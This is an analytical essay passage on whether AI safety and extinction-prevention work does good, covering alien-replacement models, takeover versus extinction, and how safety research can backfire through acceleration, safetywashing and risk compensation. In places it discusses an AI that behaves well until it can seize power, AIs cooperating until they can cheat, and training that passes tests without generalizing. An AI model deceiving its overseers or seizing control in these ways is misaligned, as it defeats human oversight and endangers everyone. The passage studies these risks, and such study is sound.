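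The first number comes from the idea that dead matter must pass through several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life, before it produces a civilization. If there are n of these hard steps, the chance that a planet completes all n within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. On planets that succeed, the steps and the remaining habitable period all have the same average length. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

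With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so we would expect most civilizations to arise in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are here so early by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising, so anyone who sees an empty sky has to be early.

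They estimate how often such civilizations arise by assuming that today is a fairly typical date for one to begin. They infer that expansion is fast because we don't see any of these civilizations. Slow expanders would already look enormous in our sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does. They conclude that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. If so, f would be high.

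We may be alone, as Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued. Traditional estimates of the number of civilizations multiply best guesses for the number of planets, the chance of life on each, and other factors. This hides how little anyone knows about the origin of life, where estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude. As an invented example, suppose the expected number of other civilizations in the observable universe is equally likely to be one million or one millionth. The average is about 500,000, yet there is about a 50% chance that there are no others.

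An empty sky is also weaker evidence against expanding civilizations if their expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that our observations count against conspicuous civilizations but don't rule out machines that spread quietly.

### What our own existence tells us

The answer depends heavily on what we should infer from the fact that we exist, and there are two popular approaches. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains that the self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from a reference class of similar life. This favours theories in which we are typical, however many civilizations there are. The self-indication assumption favours theories in which something like us was more likely to arise. Suppose one theory predicts a hundred civilizations like ours, another predicts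 one, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. The self-indication assumption then makes the first theory a hundred times as likely as the second, while the self-sampling assumption need not favour either.

In Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), the chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends heavily on the anthropic assumption. The model starts from bullish, balanced and bearish versions of beliefs similar to those of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, then accounts for when humanity arose and the absence of visible aliens. With the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are alone is below 0.1% in every version. With the self-sampling assumption, and a reference class of civilizations that have not yet expanded, it is 64%, 85% or 92%, depending on the version.

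The second set of results conflicts with those of Hanson and colleagues, though they implicitly use the same assumption. Cook suspects they mistakenly switched reference classes. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compare humanity with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. To argue that humanity is early, they compare it with all civilizations, including those around much longer-lived stars. If they had kept to the smaller class, humanity would not look especially early, and there would be less need to invoke aliens to explain its timing.

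Cook's result depends on whether planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. If they can, we appeared surprisingly early, and even the self-sampling assumption makes aliens likely. An astronomical discovery could therefore greatly change the value of preventing human extinction.

### Estimates of the share others would recover

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché, 2025) estimates f from two of these models, Cook's and a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden that Riché considers more conservative. In Finnveden's model, humanity gets about 5% of the universe it could reach, and 36% of that share would stay empty if we never arrived, so f is 64%. Riché gets 84% from Cook's model by measuring areas on a published graph.

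Both figures depend on a choice of decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. In a large enough universe, a donor would have exact copies on distant planets who choose whatever she chooses, and on the evidential view she should count the results of their choices too.

An invented example shows why this changes f. Suppose our part of the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded. If it is empty, humanity would get 100 units of resources, all of which would go unused without us. If it is crowded, humanity would get 10 units, and others would recover 9 of them without us. A donor who counts only her own effects has 100 + 10 units at stake, of which 100 + 1 would be lost, so f is only 8%. The empty case dominates because humanity would get more resources in it. But a crowded universe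 also contains more copies of her, say 50 for each one in an empty universe. If she counts the effects of all her copies, 100 + 500 units are at stake and 100 + 50 would be lost, so f is 75%.

Riché's estimates show the same pattern.

| Model | f if exact copies count | f if only causal effects count |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | 64% | At most 1% |
| Cook | 84% | At most 50% |

A donor who accepts the self-indication assumption should use a high f even with causal decision theory, because she already believes that the universe is crowded. A donor who rejects both that assumption and evidential decision theory should use a low f. Riché suggests that someone torn between the two decision theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because counting all the copies makes the stakes much larger. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that we can compare stakes across decision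 theories on a single scale, and it lets a theory with large enough stakes determine the choice, however unlikely the donor thinks that theory is.

Other civilizations might reach our share of the universe up to 40 billion years later than we would, and many stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché guesses that this delay lowers the 84% only slightly, to about 79%, partly because the most useful energy may not be in stars.

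### Intelligence evolving again on Earth

The replacements might also come from Earth. If people die out but other complex life survives, another species could build a civilization before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Riché puts the remaining time at one to two billion years and guesses a 20% chance of a second spacefaring civilization. Tarsney's model includes this possibility among the events that cut short the difference a donor makes.

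It is tempting to argue that since intelligence evolved fairly quickly after complex animals appeared, it would do so again. The hard-steps model gives a reason for caution. On a planet that produces observers, every hard step looks fairly quick, no matter how unlikely it was, because planets where it took too long have nobody to notice. The chance of a repeat depends on how long we would have to wait without that selection. If the missing steps take t billion years on average, the chance of completing them in the next 1.1 billion is roughly 1 − e^(−1.1/t):

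| Average wait | Chance of a second civilization |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion years | 89% |
| 5 billion years | 20% |
| 50 billion years | 2% |

Riché's guess therefore means an average wait of about five billion years. The right figure also depends on what caused the extinction. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave other apes alive and most of the steps complete, but a disaster that left only microbes would undo several of them.

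A second civilization from Earth would be at most about a billion years behind us and could reach most of the same stars. If it has a 20% chance of arising, f rises from 1% to 21% for a donor who thinks we are alone, but only from 84% to 87% for one who thinks the universe is crowded.

### How good alien civilizations would be

The simplest argument for setting *a* close to 1 is that we have no reason to think humanity is special. If we know almost nothing about other civilizations, our best guess may be that they are about as good as ours. Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) adds an argument from selection. Whoever shapes a spacefaring civilization has probably come through a series of winner-takes-nearly-all races, along with evolutionary pressure and various filters, which would narrow the range of its possible values.

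But a narrower range isn't necessarily a better one. Hanson and colleagues point out that selection favours behaviour that leads to expansion, largely regardless of motive, so the civilizations that spread might care mostly about spreading. If humanity's future were as bleak as everyone else's for this reason, *a* would be close to 1, but *V* would be small and there would be less to lose or replace.

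The selection argument also weakens the case for work on AI, which is a problem for people who use it to favour that work over preventing extinction. If competition pushes every expanding civilization towards the same values, human-run and AI-run civilizations should converge as well, so preventing an AI takeover would matter less too. The argument from ignorance about aliens doesn't have this problem, since we can be ignorant about aliens and still know something about a particular AI.

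There is also reason to expect a to be below 1, because we are judging by human values, which humans are more likely than aliens to share. The earlier argument that AIs may learn moral concepts from human writing doesn't apply to aliens, who haven't read it. On the other hand, someone appalled by factory farming might hope that the average alien civilization treats weaker creatures better than we do. That hope would need evidence that humans are unusually callous, not just callous, because aliens may have become powerful in much the same way we did.

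Contact between civilizations complicates both f and a. In Cook's simple model of conflict, civilizations fight for the whole region they could reach. The losers get nothing and the winner gets only what it could have reached alone, so war wastes resources on average. If such a war is very likely, a total utilitarian should act as though no other civilizations were nearby, because there is much less to gain in a crowded universe. Trade has the opposite effect. Cook supposes that a civilization can spend resources on another's behalf and get benefits elsewhere in return. Depending on one parameter, such deals are worth making with the owners of either 37% or 90% of the space that others control. Humanity's presence could therefore make a crowded universe better through trade or worse by adding another side to a war, and we can't tell from either model which is more likely.

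### Extinction compared with an expanding rogue AI

If aliens exist, human extinction and AI takeover would have different long-term effects. Extinction would leave other star systems open to aliens or a later species from Earth, whereas an AI that took over and expanded would use those systems itself and keep both out.

Suppose a human-run future is worth 1 and a future run by a rogue AI, with no conscious minds, is worth 0. If humanity avoids extinction from other causes, it still has a 30% chance of losing control to such an AI, so survival is worth 0.7 on average. Alien civilizations face the same danger from their own AIs, so they also average 0.7 per unit of resources. If f is 0.8, they would produce 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 after our extinction.

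| | If nobody else exists | If others recover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Value left after extinction | 0 | 0.56 |
| Value left after an expanding takeover | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from preventing extinction | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Gain from preventing the takeover | 1 | 1 |

The value of preventing extinction falls by 80%, while the value of preventing the takeover doesn't change. (This leaves out humanity's smaller share of a universe with aliens, which reduces both values by the same proportion.) The two disasters are equally bad in an empty universe, but takeover is worse in one with aliens. A donor choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety should therefore lean further towards AI safety if she thinks the universe is crowded, provided the AI safety work aims to prevent takeover by an AI that would expand.

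That condition matters because an AI that killed everyone and then broke down, or never left the solar system, would leave most of the stars for other civilizations. In the table, such an AI would do almost as little harm to the distant future as any other cause of extinction. Work that made rogue AIs less likely to expand, but no less likely to take over, would achieve little in an empty universe but could save up to 0.56 in one where other civilizations would settle the stars.

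The ranking can also reverse. Extinction would again be the worse outcome if the AI's civilization contained happy minds and was worth more than 0.56. If aliens were likely to fill the universe with suffering, an expanding AI with no conscious minds would at least keep them out of our part of it.

### Discount, reversal or indeterminacy

For a donor with definite probabilities, the chance that aliens would replace humanity usually just reduces the expected value of preventing extinction. If a is 0.9, extinction still loses 42% of V on Riché's conservative estimate and 24% on his best guess. That reduction hardly matters given the numbers in Greaves and MacAskill's case. If $100 of work against extinction would save a trillion lives when replacement is ignored, it still saves about 240 billion on Riché's best guess.

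Reversing the sign takes a larger a than many people would accept, and how large depends on f.

| Share others recover (f) | Preventing extinction does harm if a is above |
|---|---|
| 84% | 1.19 |
| 64% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 100 |

On the causal view, aliens would have to be at least twice as good as us for preventing extinction to be bad. On the evidential view, an advantage of about 20% could be enough, and that seems hard to rule out. A donor with imprecise credences who sets f at 84% and allows any a from 0.8 to 1.3 gets a result between +33% and −9% of V. For the same $100, the result ranges from 330 billion lives saved to 90 billion lost, so she can't say whether preventing extinction is good.

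She could reply that her ignorance about aliens is closer to simple cluelessness. With no evidence that they are better or worse than humans, she should set a at exactly 1, which makes survival good for any f below 100%. This reply is reasonable and probably the best available. It is weakest for someone who already suspects that humanity's future is only slightly good. If a human future were worth 0.05 per unit of resources and the average alien one 0.10, a would be 2, even though the gap is tiny compared with how good or bad a future could be. Her doubts about whether survival is good at all would then also make the comparison with aliens unstable.

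## How AI safety work can raise the risks it aims to lower

Even if a donor has settled all of these questions and is sure that an AI takeover would be a disaster, her grant to AI safety does good only if it makes a takeover less likely. This is the third premise of the escape argument. The researchers she funds are trying to prevent a takeover, which is a reason to expect the grant to help, but their methods may also make AI more useful and so attract more investment. Developers may respond to safer systems by moving faster, warnings about AI may inspire people to build it, and partial successes may make companies overconfident. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

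### Safety methods that make AI more useful

The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017. He thought researchers needed a basic way to train AI on human judgments before they could tackle the harder problem of supervising AIs whose actions people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

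Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, answers critics who think RLHF hastened dangerous AI by making AI more profitable. He says RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. He adds that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. He guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

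Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion below the post. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%, and guessed that without the release, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka expected the new money to speed up AGI three to five times as much as typical AI spending.

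Christiano and Habryka never settled how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano credited the easy-to-use chat format and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was guessing as an outsider. OpenAI had also released two similar models a few months apart, and only the second used RLHF. Christiano thought the second was modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed the training data too.

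One commenter argued that Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF undermines itself. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved little for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that most research just makes things happen sooner, which can still matter a lot. His reply is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Developing RLHF a year early gives safety researchers an extra year to study its failures, but it also lets companies improve their products a year sooner.

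Christiano also thinks that holding back useful methods delays AI less than it seems to, because people would underestimate AI for longer, then invest more suddenly once they noticed what it could do. He expects most of the valuable safety research to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so he prefers a gradual build-up.

How much a lost week matters depends on when it is lost. Christiano notes that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then mattered little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a later period, in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. On his baseline numbers, losing one month raises that to about 77%. A safety method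 that speeds up this final stretch by a month would have to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to offset the lost month.

Making AI more useful can also help safety, because a safety method prevents nothing if companies refuse to use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can make AI perform worse, and recommends improving their performance so that developers lose less by adopting them. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. By that standard, RLHF could have been worthwhile even though it made AI more useful, provided it improved safety more.

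### What safety benchmarks measure

Some research called safety work may simply make AI more capable. To find out how often the two overlap, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they treated it as a measure of general capability.

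They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always look safer, and −100% means they always look less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
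|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
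| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

A company could do well on the first four benchmarks just by training a bigger model, so a donor who pays for higher scores on them may be paying for capability. More capable models did worse on the last two. Scaling up won't solve those problems by itself, so research on them is more likely to lead to progress that wouldn't have happened anyway.

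These correlations don't show that safety research speeds up AI, since they could arise because capable models are better at almost everything, including safety tests. A high correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular technique does. For example, the Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. Ren and colleagues note that it may still isolate improvements in calibration when researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model.

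The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. The benchmarks also provide very little evidence about catastrophe. MACHIAVELLI comes closest, since it measures power-seeking as well as other harmful behaviour, but an AI that avoids seizing power in a text adventure might behave differently if it could seize power in the real world.

### Going faster because it is safer

Even safety research that adds nothing to capability can backfire if developers respond by taking more risks. Suppose the yearly risk from AI is the hazard per unit of progress multiplied by the speed of progress. With a hazard of 0.10 and a speed of 1, the risk is 0.10. If safety research halves the hazard to 0.05 and developers respond by going 2.5 times as fast, the risk rises to 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. If they only doubled their speed, the risk would stay at 0.10, and with any smaller increase it would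 fall.

Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman reported that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though there is strong evidence for it in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win the race.

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows that compensation can cancel more than the whole benefit of safety work, even if developers understand the risks perfectly. In his model, a lab decides how capable an AI to deploy, C, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets C + k, where k is how much better it thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab maximises

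e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

so it chooses C = S − k whenever S is greater than k. The table shows what happens when k = 1. The last column adds a limit, so that the lab can't get any benefit from raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Chance of survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
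| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

With very little safety work, AI is so dangerous that the lab deploys nothing and everyone survives. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, so the chance of survival falls. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But planes can get only so fast and cheap, so once people were flying widely, further safety improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight. The last column follows the same pattern. Compensation is strongest when developers are holding back a lot, and disappears once they have nothing more to gain from taking risks.

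Competition gives developers another reason to use up safety gains. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus precautions wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team values building a safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures the enmity between them. If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, each team chooses

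s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, disaster has a probability of 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include safety research, but a small change to their model can represent it. Suppose a team that takes no precautions causes a disaster with probability h, instead of with certainty, so that the chance of disaster is h(1 − s). Safety research lowers h. Each team then cuts its precautions until the chance of avoiding disaster is hμ/(en), or until it has none left to cut. For the same two teams:

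| Disaster risk with no precautions (h) | Precautions chosen (s) | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% |

Removing a fifth of the hazard makes disaster more likely, and removing half leaves the likelihood unchanged. Only a breakthrough that removes more than half makes the world safer than it was at the start.

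Safety work probably rarely increases total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model of AI competition, developed by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises only if the breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The two-team example makes similar assumptions, so it shows that safety work can raise risk but not that we should expect it to.

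The same model suggests that safety research is most useful when companies don't care much about safety. Careless companies already build the most powerful systems they can, so they have little room to take more risks. Somewhat careful companies are holding back, and a small improvement in safety may persuade them to build more powerful systems. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies similar reasoning to countries. If rivals are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making it safer may encourage them to use it, which can cancel some or all of the benefit or even increase the risk.

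The size of the effect therefore depends on how much AI developers are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that they were holding back much, and thought they might never do so. If they never do, compensation isn't a problem. Trammell agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change once AI could bring enormous benefits and dangers. By 2026 people were at least seriously discussing going slower, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for using the extra time on safety research. If companies do slow down because they fear catastrophe, good news about safety could make them speed up again. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) with a similar result, in which two firms keep racing only if the risk of disaster is low.

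Technical research is less likely to have this effect if something else limits the speed of AI development. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. In his model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54% if three racing companies raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. It falls to 4% if they agree on a pace that suits them jointly.

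### Safety concerns and the founding of AI companies

Several of the companies now competing to build powerful AI grew partly out of fears about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In a May 2015 email later made public through a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees with their own concerns about safety founded Anthropic. One of them was Amodei, who had managed Christiano at OpenAI and persuaded him to use feedback from real people in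 his first RLHF project.

There is good evidence that warnings about AI influenced the founders of these companies, but it is much harder to tell how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Christiano points out that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for reasons unrelated to safety. Alec Radford then developed generative pre-training, in which a transformer learns by predicting text, and that had nothing to do with alignment either. But Radford did this at OpenAI, which might not have existed without the warnings. Someone else would probably have tried the idea soon, though nobody knows how soon.

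Founding another company could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same numbers as before, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Gan also finds that total risk rises as companies join the race, even when each slows down a little. These results assume all companies are alike, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to be more careful than their rivals. Leaving aside whether it matters who leads, one careful company may not reduce the risk much. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

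Friederich thinks this kind of backfire is a general problem with work on existential risk. A group that tries to build advanced AI first, so that less careful people don't, may do so before anyone knows how to make it safe. Drawing attention to a danger can also give ideas to people who want to cause harm. A donor can partly avoid these problems by choosing what to fund. For example, they could fund research on testing AI systems rather than add a competitor by funding a company that plans to build the most powerful systems.

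### False confidence

Risk compensation can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a company can judge the danger correctly and still decide that faster progress is worth it. False confidence is a different problem, in which safety work makes people think that AI is safer than it is.

Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance that doing so causes a catastrophe is below 5%. It correctly estimates the chance at 20% and doesn't release the system. Researchers then develop a safeguard that cuts the chance to 10%, but the company estimates it at 4% from its tests and releases the system. The world now faces a 10% risk from a system that posed almost none before its release. If the tests had been accurate, the company would have waited.

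Critics of RLHF raised a version of this worry. Training on human judgments removes behaviour that looks bad to people, but it can leave behaviour that only looks fine. Companies might then see less need for a deeper solution. Christiano thinks visible problems would push companies toward one less than the critics expect. Without RLHF, he says, companies would have tried many cruder fixes first. Researchers who want to study the underlying problems can still train models without it. His reply is good if the cruder fixes would have worked about as well as RLHF, a point on which he and Habryka disagreed.

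Benchmarks can also mislead people. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They give the example of a bias test whose scores have a 76.8% correlation with general capability. Google DeepMind reported results on it as evidence of safety, although the test's creators had meant it only as a comparison for another test. This shows that companies sometimes use weak evidence to describe their models as safe, but not that they released anything they would otherwise have held back.

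People may also do less about a danger because they expect someone else to deal with it. Friederich discusses solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. If politicians see it as a realistic option, they may do less to cut emissions, so research on it could increase global warming. Trammell notes that a lab might likewise do less safety work if outsiders do more. Regulation can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, while stronger rules in the right place can improve its safety and performance.

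Nobody seems to have measured how much false confidence safety research has caused in AI. Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models, but he gives no evidence about any particular decision. He recommends work that helps people judge the danger correctly, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The commenter who doubted that labs were holding back thought that much technical safety research already does this, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. In the example above, better tests would have prevented the release, but a better safeguard might have made the company even more confident.

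### Evidence that alignment work helps

AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks critics make too much of the ways alignment research could backfire. In a discussion with MichaelStJules, he imagines two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules while the other watches television. The first team has had no feedback on its plans, and some of those plans may be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on that team. He thinks most technical safety research is similarly better than not thinking ahead at all.

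This is a good reason to expect researchers who study a problem to get better at solving it. But one team's preparation doesn't make the board game start earlier or lead anyone to play for higher stakes. MichaelStJules also points out that publishing research affects what other people do, and that they may have different priorities. Byrnes accepts that some publications carry such risks and recommends looking for them project by project.

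Recent experiments give more direct evidence about whether alignment training works. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of the company's AI model, Claude, in several ways. Training one version to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which the AI itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

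The same experiments show how easily a fix can look better than it is. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A company that ran only the original test would have thought it had solved the problem. In a more pessimistic update in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

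These results matter to anyone who uses current models, but their relevance to catastrophe depends on whether good behaviour carries over to situations in which an AI could actually take control. Researchers can't safely test that directly, and an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it had a real opportunity. The successful experiments are some evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the step from a fictional dilemma to a real chance to seize power is much larger than any Kutasov and colleagues tested.

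Christiano thinks it is an open question whether AIs will learn to deceive their trainers in this way if developers take simple precautions. He is keen on experiments that create small-scale versions of the problem, such as an AI that cooperates until it can get away with cheating. We would learn more about catastrophe from these than from tests of everyday behaviour. But one commenter objected that building an AI capable of realistic treachery might advance capabilities, which is the side effect that critics worry about.

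Estimates of how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe come from models and depend heavily on their assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator who makes an AI company move some of its computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the extra research early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Capability research keeps a fixed share of computing power, so the company can't respond to better safety by speeding up capability research. Gan also assumes in the main results that safety research doesn't advance capabilities, though he examines that possibility separately.

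The most important assumption is how much a given amount of safety research achieves. In Gan's baseline, a year of research using 5% of a company's computing power cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. He chose this rate to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict outside safety assessments and a government limit on risk would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which studies the same kind of danger, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it. If the research did not reduce the danger at all, moving computing power to it from customers would leave the chance of catastrophe at 75%, and any speed-up that came with the research would do harm with no benefit to offset it.

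## Whether the intended effects outweigh the side effects

A donor deciding whether to fund AI safety work needs to know whether the good it is likely to do outweighs the harm. A list of ways it might do harm doesn't settle this, because almost anything worth doing can backfire. Many people who work on existential risk think the good clearly outweighs the harm, because the stakes are so large and people who try to reduce a danger usually succeed at least a little.

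### The dominance argument

Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Most of an act's long-run value depends on how it changes the probability of an existential catastrophe.
2. People who deliberately try to lower that probability are more likely to lower it than to raise it.
3. The act's other effects are small by comparison, or as likely to be good as bad, or work by changing the same probability, in which case premise 2 already covers them.

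If a catastrophe would make the future worse, it seems to follow that the work does good in expectation.

In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen defends a more modest claim of this kind. He thinks some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even if our estimates of the long run vary enormously, and that having even a slight idea about some major consequences makes cluelessness less of a problem. In the dominance argument, though, the large benefit is also in the long run, and nobody will ever observe it directly.

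Greaves and MacAskill support premise 2 by contrasting AI safety with simple cluelessness. They have in mind that a grant might make AI safer, as the researchers intend, rather than that it might by chance lead to the birth of an unusually good person several centuries from now. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. This is plausible, but they don't offer much evidence for it, and it covers only half of what the argument needs.

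The other half is the size of the effects. Let q be the chance that the work lowers the risk, u the average reduction if it does, and d the average increase if it backfires. The work lowers the risk on balance only if

q × u > (1 − q) × d.

| Average harm from a backfire, relative to the average benefit from a success | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
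| Twice as large | 67% |
| Five times as large | 83% |

A donor could be 60% confident that a project will help and still be wrong to fund it, if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. Improving a training method slightly may lower the risk a little, while helping to start another company in the race could raise it a lot.

Greaves and MacAskill consider how pessimistic a reasonable person could be. They describe someone who expects only 100 trillion future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of its value. For this person, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets would save. Greaves and MacAskill think such beliefs are unreasonable, and they doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions includes one that gives so low a figure. But the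 figure is still positive, so the example doesn't show whether a reasonable function could give a negative one, which is what a donor worried about backfire wants to know.

*On the Prospects of Longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) gives a general reason to worry about the side effects. MacAskill is optimistic about the long-term future partly because people sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but reply that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good. If they are right, the donor can't assume that side effects are symmetric.

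How much the side effects of safety work matter depends on how AI development would go without it. A random blow to a working watch nearly always makes it worse, because nearly every other arrangement of its parts is worse. The same blow does less damage to a watch that is already broken. Similarly, someone who thinks AI development is probably going fine should worry more about side effects than someone who thinks it is heading for disaster.

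### How much a donor has to estimate

*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists 15 factors that affect whether reducing existential risk is good for the long-term future. They include the welfare of wild animals, whether digital minds are possible, what other civilizations would do, and how all the factors interact. According to the post, nobody can weigh them without judgment calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines.

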